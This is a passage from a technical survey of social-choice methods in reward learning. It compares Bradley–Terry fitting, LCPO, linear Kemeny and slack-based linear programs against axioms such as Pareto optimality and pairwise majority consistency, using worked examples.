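Let p be the actual share of people who prefer one response to another. Let q be the average of p over all the pairs that the representation cannot tell apart from this one, and let s be the share that the reward model predicts. The excess loss is the difference between the model's loss and that of a predictor that knew every p. It splits exactly into two parts:

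excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ q) + average of KL(q ‖ s).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between two percentages. The first part is the loss from using a coarse representation, which blurs differences between responses. The second is the loss from fitting one reward to the preferences the representation still captures, and it stays positive if those preferences form a cycle.

The paper's example has three responses, a, b and c, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two thirds of people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. If the representation keeps both features, the three responses stay distinct. The best rewards are all equal, so the model predicts 50% where the actual share is 67%, a loss of 0.057 per pair. If the representation keeps only the first feature, a and c look the same. On average, 50% of people prefer b to this merged response,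 so equal rewards fit the merged preferences perfectly, and the loss of 0.057 per pair comes from merging a and c.

Adding the second feature moved all of the loss from one part to the other but left the total unchanged. More generally, if a finer representation keeps all the information in a coarser one and the second stage is unrestricted, every reward function that the coarser one allows is still available. Making the representation finer in this way therefore cannot raise the lowest achievable loss.

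This limits the paper's claim that the largest representation can be suboptimal. Its main theorem gives a lower bound in which the loss from blurring falls as the representation grows, while a bound on the loss from cycles rises. The theorem covers only reward models whose predicted share for every pair is no further from 50% than the actual share, q. Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting can violate this condition, which the paper calls mild. In the colour example, the model predicted 78% for blue over green when the actual share was 60%.

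The paper also reports experiments on synthetic preferences and real data, including joke ratings and sushi rankings. As the representation grew, the first part of the loss fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. Where each larger representation contained the smaller ones, exact fitting could not have produced that rise. A more likely cause is imperfect optimisation or estimation, which may still matter to developers but does not result from cycles.

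The paper also analyses training the representation and the reward together while the policy changes which responses people compare. It proves that neither part of the loss is guaranteed to fall from round to round, and that the process can settle only when every response the policy produces has the same reward. The second conclusion depends on the update rule, which multiplies each response's current probability by exp(β r) in every round, so any remaining reward gap keeps shifting the policy. The usual RLHF objective penalises distance from a fixed starting model, so the policy can settle while the rewards still differ.

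According to the decomposition, a larger model can reduce the loss caused by blurring but cannot make cyclic preferences fit a single reward. The decomposition does not measure violations of Pareto optimality or pairwise majority consistency. In the linear counterexample, the weights that violated Pareto optimality had a lower loss than the best weights that tied the two near-duplicates.

### Comparisons spread evenly in every direction

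The other remedy is to keep the linear model and change the data. A comparison between a and b affects a linear fit only through the difference between their feature vectors. The direction of this difference determines which voters prefer a, and its length scales the reward gap.

Hollender and Kraiczy therefore restate PO in terms of directions. If every voter's reward rises in some direction, the fitted reward must rise in it too, whether or not the data contain a comparison along it. When such a direction exists, this is the same as requiring the fitted weights to be a combination of the voters' weights with no negative coefficients. The linear counterexample fails this test because its fitted weights of (0.42, 0.09) are about 0.02 times the majority's weights of (1, 4) minus 0.40 times the third voter's weights of (−1, 0).

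They prove that the best linear reward satisfies this stronger version of PO under these assumptions:

- The reward and every voter's preferences are linear in the same fixed features.
- Every voter judges every comparison, always in line with their own weights.
- The comparisons point in all directions equally often. This describes a continuous distribution, in effect an infinite dataset.
- All feature differences have the same length.
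- The loss is convex, never decreases, is bounded below and is differentiable with a positive slope at zero.
- At least two voters' weight vectors point in different directions. Otherwise the Bradley–Terry loss has no finite optimum.

The proof relies on symmetry. A voter's total loss depends only on the length of the fitted weights θ and the angle between θ and the voter's own weights v. At a given length, a smaller angle gives a lower loss. Suppose every voter prefers a step in the direction u, where u has length 1, but θ · u is negative. Reflecting θ in the hyperplane perpendicular to u keeps its length the same and raises θ · v by −2(θ · u)(u · v), which is positive for every voter. Every voter's loss falls, so θ was not optimal. If θ · u is zero, the same argument works with a slightly different unanimous direction that makes it negative. Hollender and Kraiczy use a rotation instead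 of a reflection, and they also show that an optimum exists and that it is not zero when the voters agree on some direction.

At the optimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, θ points in the same direction as the average of the voters' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. The directions that a voter prefers fill a half-sphere centred on that voter's weight vector, so the voter's choices together pull θ along that vector. The model's predictions pull back along θ. These pulls cancel at the optimum, which gives the average. An average has no negative coefficients, so PO follows.

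With the voters from the linear counterexample, this average points along (−0.26, 0.97). Evenly spread data restore PO, since the fit now ranks c′ above c, as all three voters do. PMC still fails because the fit gives the first feature a negative weight and so ranks b above a, although two of the three voters prefer a.

Hollender and Kraiczy's counterexample for PMC has two groups of voters, one that cares only about x and one that cares only about y. If the groups are equal in size, the loss is symmetric in the two features, so the fitted weight vector points at 45 degrees. The optimum changes continuously with the groups' sizes, so the vector is still close to 45 degrees when the x group has a tiny majority, but PMC then requires it to point exactly along x.

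With a split of 51% to 49%, the Bradley–Terry fit points at about 44 degrees. It contradicts the majority on 24% of directions and the minority on 26%. A fit that satisfied PMC would never contradict the majority but would contradict the minority on half of all directions. If two in every hundred voters moved from the majority to the minority, PMC would require the opposite result. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that a developer should want the result to change so much, and this seems right when the groups are nearly equal.

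Comparisons of unequal length can lead to a PO violation even when their directions are uniform. In another example by Hollender and Kraiczy, comparisons are longer the closer they are to vertical. A given weight on the vertical feature then produces larger reward gaps, so a smaller vertical weight fits the data, and the fitted weights tilt towards the horizontal. If the longest comparisons are 10% longer than the shortest, the tilt is about one degree. That is enough to violate PO when two groups of nearly equal size have almost opposite preferences, because they agree on only a narrow range of directions.

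A developer can equalise the lengths by dividing each reward gap in the loss by the distance between the two feature vectors. This may help even when the directions are uneven. In the four-candidate version of the linear counterexample, it changes the fitted weights to about (−0.40, 2.02), which rank c′ above c but still rank b above a, against the majority. No theorem guarantees this partial repair for an arbitrary dataset.

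Varying lengths are harmless if they follow the same bounded distribution in every direction and for every voter, as they would if candidates were drawn independently and uniformly from a solid ball. A solid ellipsoid would also work, because stretching the features does not change the rewards a linear fit produces.

Language-model features are unlikely to have such a regular shape. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for imbalance with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Developers could then reweight the existing comparisons or collect new ones. The paper does not establish how many comparisons would be enough, and the number could be large with thousands of features.

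In the abstract of the paper's ICLR 2026 version, Hollender and Kraiczy made a stronger claim, that with uniform data, broad classes of loss-based rules "exactly recover the axiomatic guarantees." The revised paper limits the guarantee to PO, adds the condition on lengths and proves that PMC can fail. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* credits them with enforcing both axioms by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss, which goes beyond what the revised paper proves.

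### Reweighting to resist near-duplicates

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, reweight the comparisons instead to limit the effect of near-copies of an answer. Unrestricted Bradley–Terry fitting follows the Borda score, so near-copies of one answer can change how the others rank. In the colour example, red falls behind blue when green's share of the candidates is below a fifth. Adding three near-copies of red would cut that share from a third to a sixth.

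Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response similar enough to an existing one changes no reward by more than an arbitrarily small amount. The two similar responses must also receive nearly equal rewards. Procaccia and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting with the usual penalty on large rewards is not robust in this sense.

Their alternative gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. It then multiplies the loss for each pair by both responses' weights. For three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) reduces the third response's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, not far from the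 original 0.375, and the other two weights barely change.

They prove that this weighted method is robust if annotators' rewards vary smoothly with the features and the data reflect the true share of votes on every pair. The method ranks responses by a weighted version of the Borda score, so when every response has its own reward, it still satisfies PO and can still violate PMC.

Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The standard method gave romance the highest average reward on the original data and art the highest after the researchers added near-copies. The average rewards hardly changed with the weighted method. The researchers built the datasets to show the problem and draw no conclusion about how often it occurs in practice.

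The weights depend on how the developer measures similarity. In the colour example, the winner now depends on how much of the response space is closest to green instead of on the number of copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that, in general, the method requires developers to specify when responses count as close instead of detecting duplicates.

Clone-robust weights can also work against equalising lengths, because they reduce the influence of comparisons between near-duplicates while equalising lengths increases it. The violations of PO in the linear, polynomial and neural-network examples all involve near-duplicates. In the four-candidate example, if the weights give equal shares to a, to b and to the pair c and c′, the linear fit returns to about (0.47, 0) and ranks c above c′, although every voter prefers c′.

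Giving less influence to comparisons between near-duplicate responses matters little when the responses differ only by a synonym. But a medical answer that recommends 50 mg of a drug instead of 5 mg may have almost the same features as the correct answer. Annotators would then strongly and unanimously prefer the correct one, contrary to the assumption that rewards vary smoothly, and giving that comparison less influence would be a mistake.

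## Linear aggregation rules designed to satisfy the axioms

Neither a richer reward class nor evenly spread comparisons guarantees pairwise majority consistency. Ge and colleagues instead changed the rule that turns votes into rewards. They kept linear rewards and still assumed that every voter ranks every candidate and that each ranking is feasible.

### Penalising disagreement with the majority

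The first rule applies the same loss function to majority preferences instead of individual votes. For each pair on which a majority prefers a to b, it adds one penalty ℓ(r(b) − r(a)), whether the vote was 51 to 49 or unanimous. With the Bradley–Terry loss, this is the same as fitting to majority labels. This method can satisfy both axioms when every response has its own reward. With linear rewards, it satisfies PMC but not PO.

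To prove PMC, we can shift ℓ so that its infimum is 0. If some weight vector θ produces the PMC ranking, multiplying θ by larger and larger numbers widens every gap in the majority's favour, so the total loss approaches 0. Any other ranking reverses at least one majority preference, and that pair alone contributes a loss of at least ℓ(0). Only the PMC ranking can therefore bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0. This argument requires ℓ to be nondecreasing and ℓ(0) to be above the infimum, but ℓ does not have to be convex.

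In the six-candidate example where ordinary linear fitting failed, this rule returns the majority's ranking, which puts c′ back above c. But it needs large weights. The Bradley–Terry total for every other ranking stays above ℓ(0), and along the majority voters' direction (1, 4) the total falls below ℓ(0) only when those weights are multiplied by about 13.5. The reward gap between a and c is then 81, although the vote between them was two to one.

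A limit on the length of the weight vector can undo the guarantee. In Hollender and Kraiczy's single-voter example, where the one voter is also the majority, the fit with weights of length 1 ranked y above z against that voter's preference. For any fixed limit, the same failure occurs if z is close enough to y. In the unrestricted case, by contrast, a penalty on large rewards repaired the method. The hinge loss avoids part of the problem because it reaches zero at finite weights, as soon as every majority gap is at least 1.

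### Why majorities are not enough

A rule is majority-only if its output depends only on which side wins each pair. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear majority-only rule violates PO, whatever loss it uses. The Copeland rule, which is majority-only but not linear, satisfies both axioms.

A majority-only rule that satisfied PO would also satisfy PMC. Suppose a profile has a feasible PMC ranking. If every voter submitted that ranking instead, the majorities would be the same, so the rule would have to return the same output. PO requires that output to be the PMC ranking, so the rule must return it for the original profile too.

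The counterexample has nine candidates, four features and five voters. For each feature i, candidate pᵢ has a value of 1 on that feature, candidate nᵢ has −1, and both have 0 on the other features. The ninth candidate, s, has 1/5 on every feature. If the features are qualities such as accuracy and brevity, each p excels at one quality, each n is poor at one, and s is slightly good at all four.

No linear reward can rank s first. The reward of s is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, so it is at most four fifths of the largest absolute value among them. For the feature whose weight has that absolute value, the p candidate scores higher than s if the weight is positive, and the n candidate does if it is negative.

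Yet a majority prefers s to every other candidate. Majorities also prefer every p to every n. Among the p candidates, p₁ beats p₂ and p₃, p₂ beats p₃ and p₄, p₃ beats p₄, and p₄ beats p₁. Among the n candidates, these majorities are reversed.

Several profiles produce exactly these majorities. In all of them, each voter ranks one p candidate first, then s, then the other three p candidates, and then the n candidates in the reverse order of the p candidates, so the order of the p candidates determines the whole ranking.

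| Candidate that the rule puts above s | The five voters' orders of p₁ to p₄ |
|---|---|
| p₁ | 2134, 3124, 3241, and 4123 twice |
| p₂ | 1234 twice, 3241 twice, and 4123 |
| p₃ | 1234 twice, 2341 twice, and 4123 |
| p₄ | 1234 twice, 2413 twice, and 3412 |

A majority-only rule returns the same ranking for all four profiles, and that ranking must put some candidate above s. If that candidate is p₃, the rule violates PO on the third profile, where everyone ranks s second and nobody ranks p₃ first, so all five voters prefer s to p₃. The same argument applies to the other profiles. If the rule puts an n candidate above s, it violates PO on every profile, because each voter ranks s above all the n candidates.

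The violation can be large. Fitting the majority-based Bradley–Terry loss to these majorities assigns rewards of about 2.8 to p₁ and p₂ and 1.9 to s. At β = 5, training would multiply the odds of p₁ against s by about 100, even on the first profile, where all five voters prefer s to p₁.

Ge and colleagues write that this construction has a PMC ranking that is not feasible. This is a minor error, since the four p candidates form a majority cycle and so no PMC ranking exists. The theorem does not depend on this claim.

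### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

The proof suggests what a better rule needs, which is to know which preferences are unanimous as well as which side has the majority. Ge and colleagues' rule, leximax Copeland subject to PO (LCPO), uses both. It works as follows:

1. List every unanimous pair and compute each candidate's Copeland score.
2. Starting with the top position, take the unplaced candidate with the highest score, breaking ties in a fixed order.
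3. Check whether any linear reward can put this candidate in the position while keeping the candidates already placed in order and respecting every unanimous preference.
4. If so, place it and move to the next position. If not, try the candidate with the next highest score.

Step 3 is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. It requires r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 for every pair in which the ranking must place a above b. These pairs include all the unanimous ones, those involving candidates already placed, and the candidate under test paired with each unplaced candidate. Requiring a gap of 1 instead of any positive gap excludes no rankings, because multiplying the weights can make any positive gap at least 1.

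The two nine-candidate profiles have the same pairwise majorities, but LCPO can return different rankings for them. Candidate s has the highest Copeland score, 8, but cannot be ranked first. Candidates p₁ and p₂ are next, with 6 each. In the first profile everyone prefers s to p₁, so LCPO ranks p₂ first and s second. In the second profile everyone prefers s to p₂, so LCPO ranks p₁ first and s second.

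LCPO satisfies four axioms:

- **Pareto optimality.** The linear programs enforce it. The rule also never gets stuck, because each voter's ranking is feasible and respects every unanimous preference. Once LCPO has filled a position, some feasible ranking still continues from there.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If a PMC ranking of m candidates exists, their Copeland scores from top to bottom are m − 1, m − 2, and so on down to 0. A PMC ranking also respects every unanimous preference. If it is feasible, each candidate passes its test in turn.
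- **Majority consistency.** A candidate that more than half of the voters put first beats all the others, so LCPO tests it first. It passes, because any of those voters' own rankings puts it on top.
- **Winner monotonicity.** Suppose LCPO ranks a first and then one voter moves a up. No other candidate's Copeland score rises and a's does not fall, so LCPO tests no new candidate before a. Nobody was unanimously preferred to a, since a came first, so no unanimous preference disappears. Any new one has a on the winning side. A candidate that could not go first before still cannot, while every permitted ranking with a on top remains permitted.

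Condorcet consistency is missing from the list because no linear rule can satisfy it. In the nine-candidate example, s beats all eight rivals, but no linear reward can rank it first. A candidate that beats every other has the highest score, so LCPO ranks it first whenever a linear reward can do so without violating a unanimous preference.

With m candidates, the rule solves at most about m²/2 linear programs, so it runs in polynomial time. That is no more than 44 programs for nine candidates, but it could be two million for 2,000 candidates. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that each program also has to include all the unanimous pairs.

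LCPO returns only a ranking, but a policy also responds to the size of the reward gaps, so a developer has to choose particular weights from the region that produces the ranking. The developer could minimise the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss within that region, but this pushes the weights towards its edge. In the six-candidate example, the loss falls towards 9.83 as the weights approach (0.22, 0.44), where c′ and c tie. The developer therefore needs to set a minimum reward gap, and neither the votes nor the axioms determine how large it should be.

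### A majority ranking that no linear reward can produce

Ge and colleagues' example of an infeasible PMC ranking is a good test of LCPO. It is similar to the nine-candidate construction but smaller, with three features, three voters and seven candidates: p₁ to p₃, n₁ to n₃, and s, which has the value 1/4 on every feature. The voters' weights can be (1, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 1).

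| Rank | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | s |
| 2 | s | s | s | p₁ |
| 3 | p₂ | p₁ | p₁ | p₂ |
| 4 | p₃ | p₃ | p₂ | p₃ |
| 5 | n₃ | n₃ | n₂ | n₃ |
| 6 | n₂ | n₁ | n₁ | n₂ |
| 7 | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₁ |

Here the majority preferences have no cycle, and they rank s first. No linear reward can rank s first, because the reward of s is at most three quarters of the largest absolute weight. The unanimous preferences are the 12 pairs in which s or a p candidate is preferred to an n candidate.

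The last column lists the candidates in order of Copeland score, from 6 for s down to 0 for n₁. LCPO tests s for first place, but the linear program has no solution. It then tests p₁, which passes because voter 1 ranks p₁ first. For second place it tests s again, which passes because voter 1 ranks s second. The remaining candidates pass in order of score, which is also voter 1's order, so the output is voter 1's ranking: p₁, s, p₂, p₃, n₃, n₂, n₁.

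This ranking contradicts the majority on one of the 21 pairs, p₁ and s, where two of the three voters prefer s. No linear ranking can agree with every majority, so none can do better. Bradley–Terry fitting does noticeably worse with the same linear rewards. It gives about 2.8, 2.4 and 2.0 to the three p candidates and 1.8 to s, so it ranks s fourth, although a majority prefers s to each of the three p candidates.

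### Other voting rules in linear form

Ge and colleagues' method is more general than LCPO. "Leximax" converts any rule that scores candidates into a linear rule by filling each position with the highest-scoring candidate that can feasibly go there. A rule that optimises over rankings is easier to convert, since it can choose the best feasible ranking. Any of these rules can also be made subject to PO.

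The linear Kemeny rule returns the feasible ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences. Because it counts disagreements, the theorem against convex losses does not apply to it. It satisfies PMC, since a PMC ranking is always the Kemeny ranking. It also satisfies separability. The number of contradictions in two merged groups is the sum of the numbers in each, so a ranking that is best for both groups is also best for the merged group.

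However, it fails PO because its count can override a unanimous preference. The counterexample from Ge and colleagues has 20 candidates, each with seven features, arranged in seven groups. The order within the first group depends on whether feature 1 has more weight than feature 2, the order within the second on whether feature 2 has more weight than feature 3, and so on, until the seventh compares feature 7 with feature 1. Every ranking that the weights can produce must reverse at least one group, because getting the expected order in all seven would require each feature to outweigh the next in a circle.

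Each of the six voters reverses a different group, and none reverses the first, so all six prefer candidate 1 to candidate 2. The first group contains only those two candidates, while the others contain three each and so three pairs. A ranking that reverses one three-candidate group, as each voter's does, contradicts 30 individual preferences in total. Reversing the first group instead contradicts 24, so linear Kemeny ranks candidate 2 above candidate 1. It also fails majority consistency on this profile, because the preference for candidate 1 is unanimous.

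Adding "subject to PO" fixes this profile but makes the rule lose separability. All six voters' rankings then tie, each contradicting 30 preferences. Suppose the rule breaks the tie in favor of voter 1's ranking. In a second group of three voters, two have voter 1's ranking and the third prefers candidate 2 to candidate 1. The rule again returns voter 1's ranking. When the groups merge, the preference for candidate 1 over candidate 2 is no longer unanimous, so the constraint no longer applies. A ranking that reverses this preference and puts candidate 2 first contradicts 32 preferences, compared with 34 for voter 1's ranking, so the rule chooses it even though eight of the nine voters put candidate 1 first.

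Leximax plurality scores each candidate by the number of voters who put it first. It ignores the rest of each ranking, so it fails PMC. If three voters rank x, y, z, two rank y, z, x and two rank z, y, x, the majority ranking is y, z, x, but plurality puts x first. It also fails PO because two candidates that nobody puts first tie at zero, even if everyone prefers one to the other.

| Rule | PO | PMC | Majority consistency | Winner monotonicity | Separability |
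|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear Kemeny | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linear Kemeny subject to PO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Leximax plurality | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two Kemeny rules in the table satisfy winner monotonicity. If a voter moves a up past k candidates, any ranking with a on top contradicts k fewer pairwise preferences than before, and every other ranking contradicts at most k fewer. So if the winning ranking had a on top, it still wins under fixed tie-breaking.

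LCPO has the best record in the table, and the axiom it violates, separability, seems to matter least for reward learning. The violation is awkward for a developer who merges datasets, but it doesn't go against anyone's stated preferences in either dataset. Linear Kemeny is also harder to compute. Ge and colleagues offer only a brute-force search over the feasible rankings, whose number grows rapidly with the number of features.

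### What LCPO needs from the data

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that LCPO looks seriously limited because real annotators do not rank thousands of responses, but they reply that the rule needs only to know which response the majority prefers in each pair and which pairs are unanimous. A developer could estimate these by sampling voters, or by fitting a weight vector to each voter to complete that voter's ranking, as earlier projects on ethical decision-making and participatory governance had done.

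Sampling identifies majorities more reliably than unanimity. If 95% of people prefer a to b, 20 randomly chosen people will all prefer a 36% of the time, and LCPO will then treat that preference as a constraint it can't violate. Mistakes can instead remove a valid constraint. If everyone prefers a but people choose the wrong response 2% of the time, at least one of the 20 will choose b in a third of cases, and LCPO will omit the constraint.

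Relaxing unanimity to a large majority, such as 90%, would reduce the second problem but remove the guarantee that a solution exists. In the construction with s, if the candidates have d features and the voters form d equal groups, each ranking a different p first and s second, then a share 1 − 1/d of the voters prefers s to any given p. With ten features that share is 90%, yet no linear reward can rank s above all ten p's.

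If the same 20 people judge every pair, their unanimous preferences are always compatible, since any one of the 20 rankings respects them all, but unanimous preferences may conflict when different people judge different pairs. In a dataset with one label per pair, every preference looks unanimous, so LCPO would have to find a linear reward that agrees with every label, and it returns nothing if none exists.

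Filling in each voter's ranking is also difficult. Suppose a voter has judged k pairs, and the feature differences of those pairs and of one further pair, a and b, are linearly independent. Weight vectors that fit all k answers can then rank either a or b higher. With hundreds or thousands of features, a few dozen answers leave most of a voter's ranking undetermined unless the developer makes additional assumptions. Nasipuri and colleagues add that checking LCPO's assumption that each voter's ranking is feasible requires collecting complete rankings.

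### One or two comparisons per voter

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) instead study how much a developer can learn from a large population when each person answers only one or two questions. They again assume that each voter has a weight vector θ, here of length 1. They aim to learn how these vectors are distributed across the population, not any individual's vector.

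One comparison per voter is enough to find the average voter, the mean of all the weight vectors. Each comparison is between two responses whose features differ in a randomly chosen direction. Suppose one voter, with weight vector θ, could answer about every direction. The preferred directions would fill a half-sphere centred on θ, so their sum, divided by the number of questions, would be a fixed multiple c of θ. With two features c is 1/π, and when the number of features d is large, it is close to 1/√(2πd).

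Because this relation holds for every voter, it also holds for averages. A developer can ask each person about a different random direction, average the directions people preferred, and divide by c. The result estimates the average weight vector, even though one answer is not enough to recover any single person's vector.

A reward based on the average of the voters' vectors maximises their average utility. Bradley–Terry fitting finds the same vector, up to length, when the comparisons spread evenly in all directions. The average vector therefore also satisfies PO, even on pairs nobody has compared, but fails PMC.

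Averaging voters' weights can favour an option that most voters reject. Suppose there are two features, 60% of voters have weights of about (0.1, 0.995), and 40% have weights of about (−0.9, 0.436). If a exceeds b by 1 on the first feature and they are equal on the second, 60% prefer a by about 0.1 and 40% prefer b by about 0.9. The average gap is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.30, in favour of b.

Halpern and colleagues point out that vote shares on a single pair of responses generally do not determine which response has the higher average utility. The 60–40 vote above, for example, fits many populations. The linear model makes the estimate possible because it lets answers about other responses show how strongly people feel. Everyone in the example would reject a gain of 1 on the first feature in exchange for a loss of 0.2 on the second, which shows that the 60% care little about the first feature.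 This conclusion relies on all weight vectors having the same length, which amounts to assuming that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall.

One comparison per voter is not enough to distinguish some kinds of disagreement. If half the population has weights near (1, 0) and the other half has weights near (−1, 0), every question splits them 50–50. A population divided between (0, 1) and (0, −1) also splits 50–50 on every question, so the comparisons cannot distinguish the two populations. A developer who wanted to avoid responses that half the public dislikes could not identify them.

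Asking each person a second question distinguishes the two populations. If the questions are about the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), everyone in the first population gives the same answer to both, and everyone in the second gives different answers. The 2026 paper proves that two comparisons per voter always suffice to identify the full distribution of weight vectors. Single answers determine its odd moments, such as the average, and the joint pattern of two answers determines the even ones, such as the variance. A single graded question, which asks whether someone prefers a response by more than some threshold, is also enough for almost every threshold.

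LCPO cannot use this extra information. Its inputs are the shares of voters who prefer each response in a pair, and asking each voter about one random pair determines those shares if enough voters answer. Asking each voter two questions is useful for other aims, such as penalising responses that please some people at the expense of others.

The number of voters required is a larger obstacle. Estimating the average voter to within an error of ε takes a number of voters proportional to d/ε². With d = 768 features, a common size for text representations, c is about 0.014, so the estimate multiplies the raw average, including its noise, by about 70. Reaching a typical error of 0.1 takes about 240,000 voters. Even an error of that size can be serious, because the average vector gets shorter as voters disagree more. If its length is only 0.1, the estimated direction may be badly wrong.

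Estimating finer details of the distribution may take a very large number of voters if each answers only two questions. For the third moment, which describes how lopsided the distribution is, the paper's upper bound on the number of voters grows like d² if each voter answers three questions and like (d + 1)¹¹ if each answers two, where d is the number of features. With 768 features, those factors are about 590,000 and more than 10³¹. A better method might need far fewer voters, but being able to identify the distribution in principle does not mean it can be estimated in practice.

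The results also assume that a developer can produce two responses whose features differ in any chosen direction. The paper calls this an engineering challenge, and it is a hard one for a language model because most directions in its feature space may not correspond to any pair of sensible responses. Two-question methods also need to know which judgments came from the same person. The paper says developers typically collect preference data without keeping annotator identifiers, so even a dataset in which each contractor judged hundreds of pairs may give only one usable judgment per voter.

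## What it costs to enforce the axioms on real preference data

LCPO is guaranteed to return a ranking only if each voter ranks responses by some linear reward, as Ge and colleagues assume. Without that assumption, it can return nothing. For example, when response length is the only feature and everyone likes the medium-length response best, no candidate passes LCPO's test for even the first position.

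In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues proposed a method that drops the assumption and lets the reward depart from linearity. Each candidate c gets its own correction ε_c, called its slack, so its reward is

r(c) = θ · x_c + ε_c.

With unlimited slack, the method could produce any ranking regardless of the features. It therefore minimizes the total slack needed to satisfy the axioms, and the paper treats that minimum as a measure of how far the voters' preferences are from what a linear reward can express.

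### The linear program

The program chooses the weights θ and the slacks to minimise the sum of |ε_c| over all candidates, subject to two kinds of constraint:

- θ · (x_a − x_b) + ε_a − ε_b ≥ η for every constrained pair, where a is the preferred candidate.
- Every weight lies between −1 and 1.

If the majorities have no cycle, the constrained pairs are all the pairs on which a majority agrees, including the unanimous ones. The margin η is the smallest reward gap that counts as respecting a preference. Without a positive margin, giving every candidate a reward of zero would satisfy every constraint. The limits on the weights fix the scale of the linear part, so the size of the slack can be compared with it.

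In the length example, a, b and c have feature values of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose everyone ranks b first, c second and a third. At η = 1, the solution with the least total slack has θ = 0.5, a slack of 1.5 for b and no slack for a or c. The rewards are then 2 for b, 1 for c and 0 for a.

A solution always exists because the constrained pairs never form a cycle. Some ranking therefore agrees with all of them, and slacks spaced η apart along that ranking satisfy every constraint even if all the weights are zero. Solving this one program also takes less computation than running LCPO, which requires solving many programs. The single program has d + 2m variables for m candidates and d features.

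When majority preferences form a cycle, some majority constraints must be dropped. Nasipuri and colleagues order the candidates by how many majority contests they lose, fewest first, and drop each majority preference for a later candidate over an earlier one. This never drops a unanimous preference, because the preferred candidate always loses fewer contests and so comes earlier.

The choice of which majorities to drop can be arbitrary. In the 23-voter example, each candidate loses one contest, so the order depends on how the developer breaks the tie. The order a, b, c drops the largest of the three majorities, the 15 to 8 preference for c over a. Ordering by votes lost would avoid most ties, but it could drop a constraint favouring a candidate that beats all the others. In the colour example, it would put red ahead of blue.

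### How much slack is needed

With all weights at zero, the slacks alone must produce the ranking. For m candidates, the total absolute slack is smallest when the slacks are spaced η apart and centered on zero. Four candidates get 1.5η, 0.5η, −0.5η and −1.5η, for a total of 4η. In general the total is η⌊m²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Using the features can only reduce the minimum, so this is an upper bound on it.

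Nasipuri and colleagues also construct profiles that need at least half this much, for any number of candidates and features. All the voters agree on one ranking, but the candidates' features are so close together that no permitted weights can create a gap of more than η/2, and the slacks have to make up the rest.

The paper correctly concludes that the total slack stays below a constant if η is at most of order 1/m². But this bound follows from the choice of units, so it is not very informative about the preferences. If a developer divides the weights, the slacks and the margin by 10, every constraint still holds and the total slack is a tenth as large. A better measure is the total slack as a share of the total slack needed without any features. In the length example, that share is 1.5 out of 2, or 75%.

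For the same reason, positive slack does not prove that a linear reward is inadequate. Let κ be the largest margin that a linear reward with weights between −1 and 1 can achieve on every constrained pair at once. If a linear reward can satisfy all the constraints, κ is positive, and the program needs no slack exactly when the margin η is at most κ. In the six-candidate example in which Bradley–Terry fitting broke both axioms, κ is 0.025, achieved by the weights (0.25, 1). With η = 0.025, the program returns these weights with no slack, and they satisfy both axioms. With η = 0.1, it needs slack, although the voters and features are the same.

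Nasipuri and colleagues give a test that does not depend on the margin. It multiplies each constrained pair's feature difference by a weight of zero or more and adds up the results. A linear reward can satisfy all the constraints if and only if this sum is nonzero for every choice of weights other than all zeros. In the length example, the difference between b and c is −1 and the difference between b and a is +1, so equal weights cancel them. Any linear reward that raises b above a must therefore lower it below c by the same amount. The developer can also see from the two cancelling preferences why the linear reward fails. Cancellation is impossible with at most d + 1 candidates in general position.

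### Scoring new responses

Each slack belongs to one candidate, so the reward model has to score the new responses produced during policy training with θ alone. The proofs that the method satisfies PO, PMC and Condorcet consistency apply to the reward with slack included, not to the linear part that a developer would use.

The linear part cannot always satisfy PO, even when some linear reward could. The program treats a unanimous preference like a 3–2 majority and decides which majorities to drop by counting defeats. So θ depends only on which side wins each pair, and the theorem of Ge and colleagues against majority-only linear rules applies. On at least one of the four nine-candidate profiles in that proof, θ must violate a unanimous preference, whereas LCPO respects every unanimous preference on all four. Nasipuri and colleagues' claim that developers lose nothing by using their program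 where LCPO applies is therefore true only if the slacks are part of the reward.

Minimising total slack can also produce a poor linear part. In the paper's example, one voter ranks four candidates that have a single feature:

| Candidate | Feature | Voter's rank |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | −3 | 4 |
| c₂ | −2 | 2 |
| c₃ | −1 | 1 |
| c₄ | 60 | 3 |

At η = 1, the smallest total slack is 3.03, reached at the weight θ = −1/62. Without the slacks, a negative weight ranks the candidates c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, which contradicts the voter on four of the six pairs. A positive weight reverses the ranking and contradicts the voter on only two pairs, but it needs a total slack of more than 4.

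The second program therefore adds a charge for the errors of the linear part. It minimises

total slack + λ × sum over constrained pairs of max(0, η − θ · (x_a − x_b)),

under the same constraints, where λ sets the importance of the second term. Each pair's charge is the amount by which the linear part alone falls short of the margin. Ideally the program would count the reversed pairs, but that requires an integer program, which computers cannot solve efficiently at this scale.

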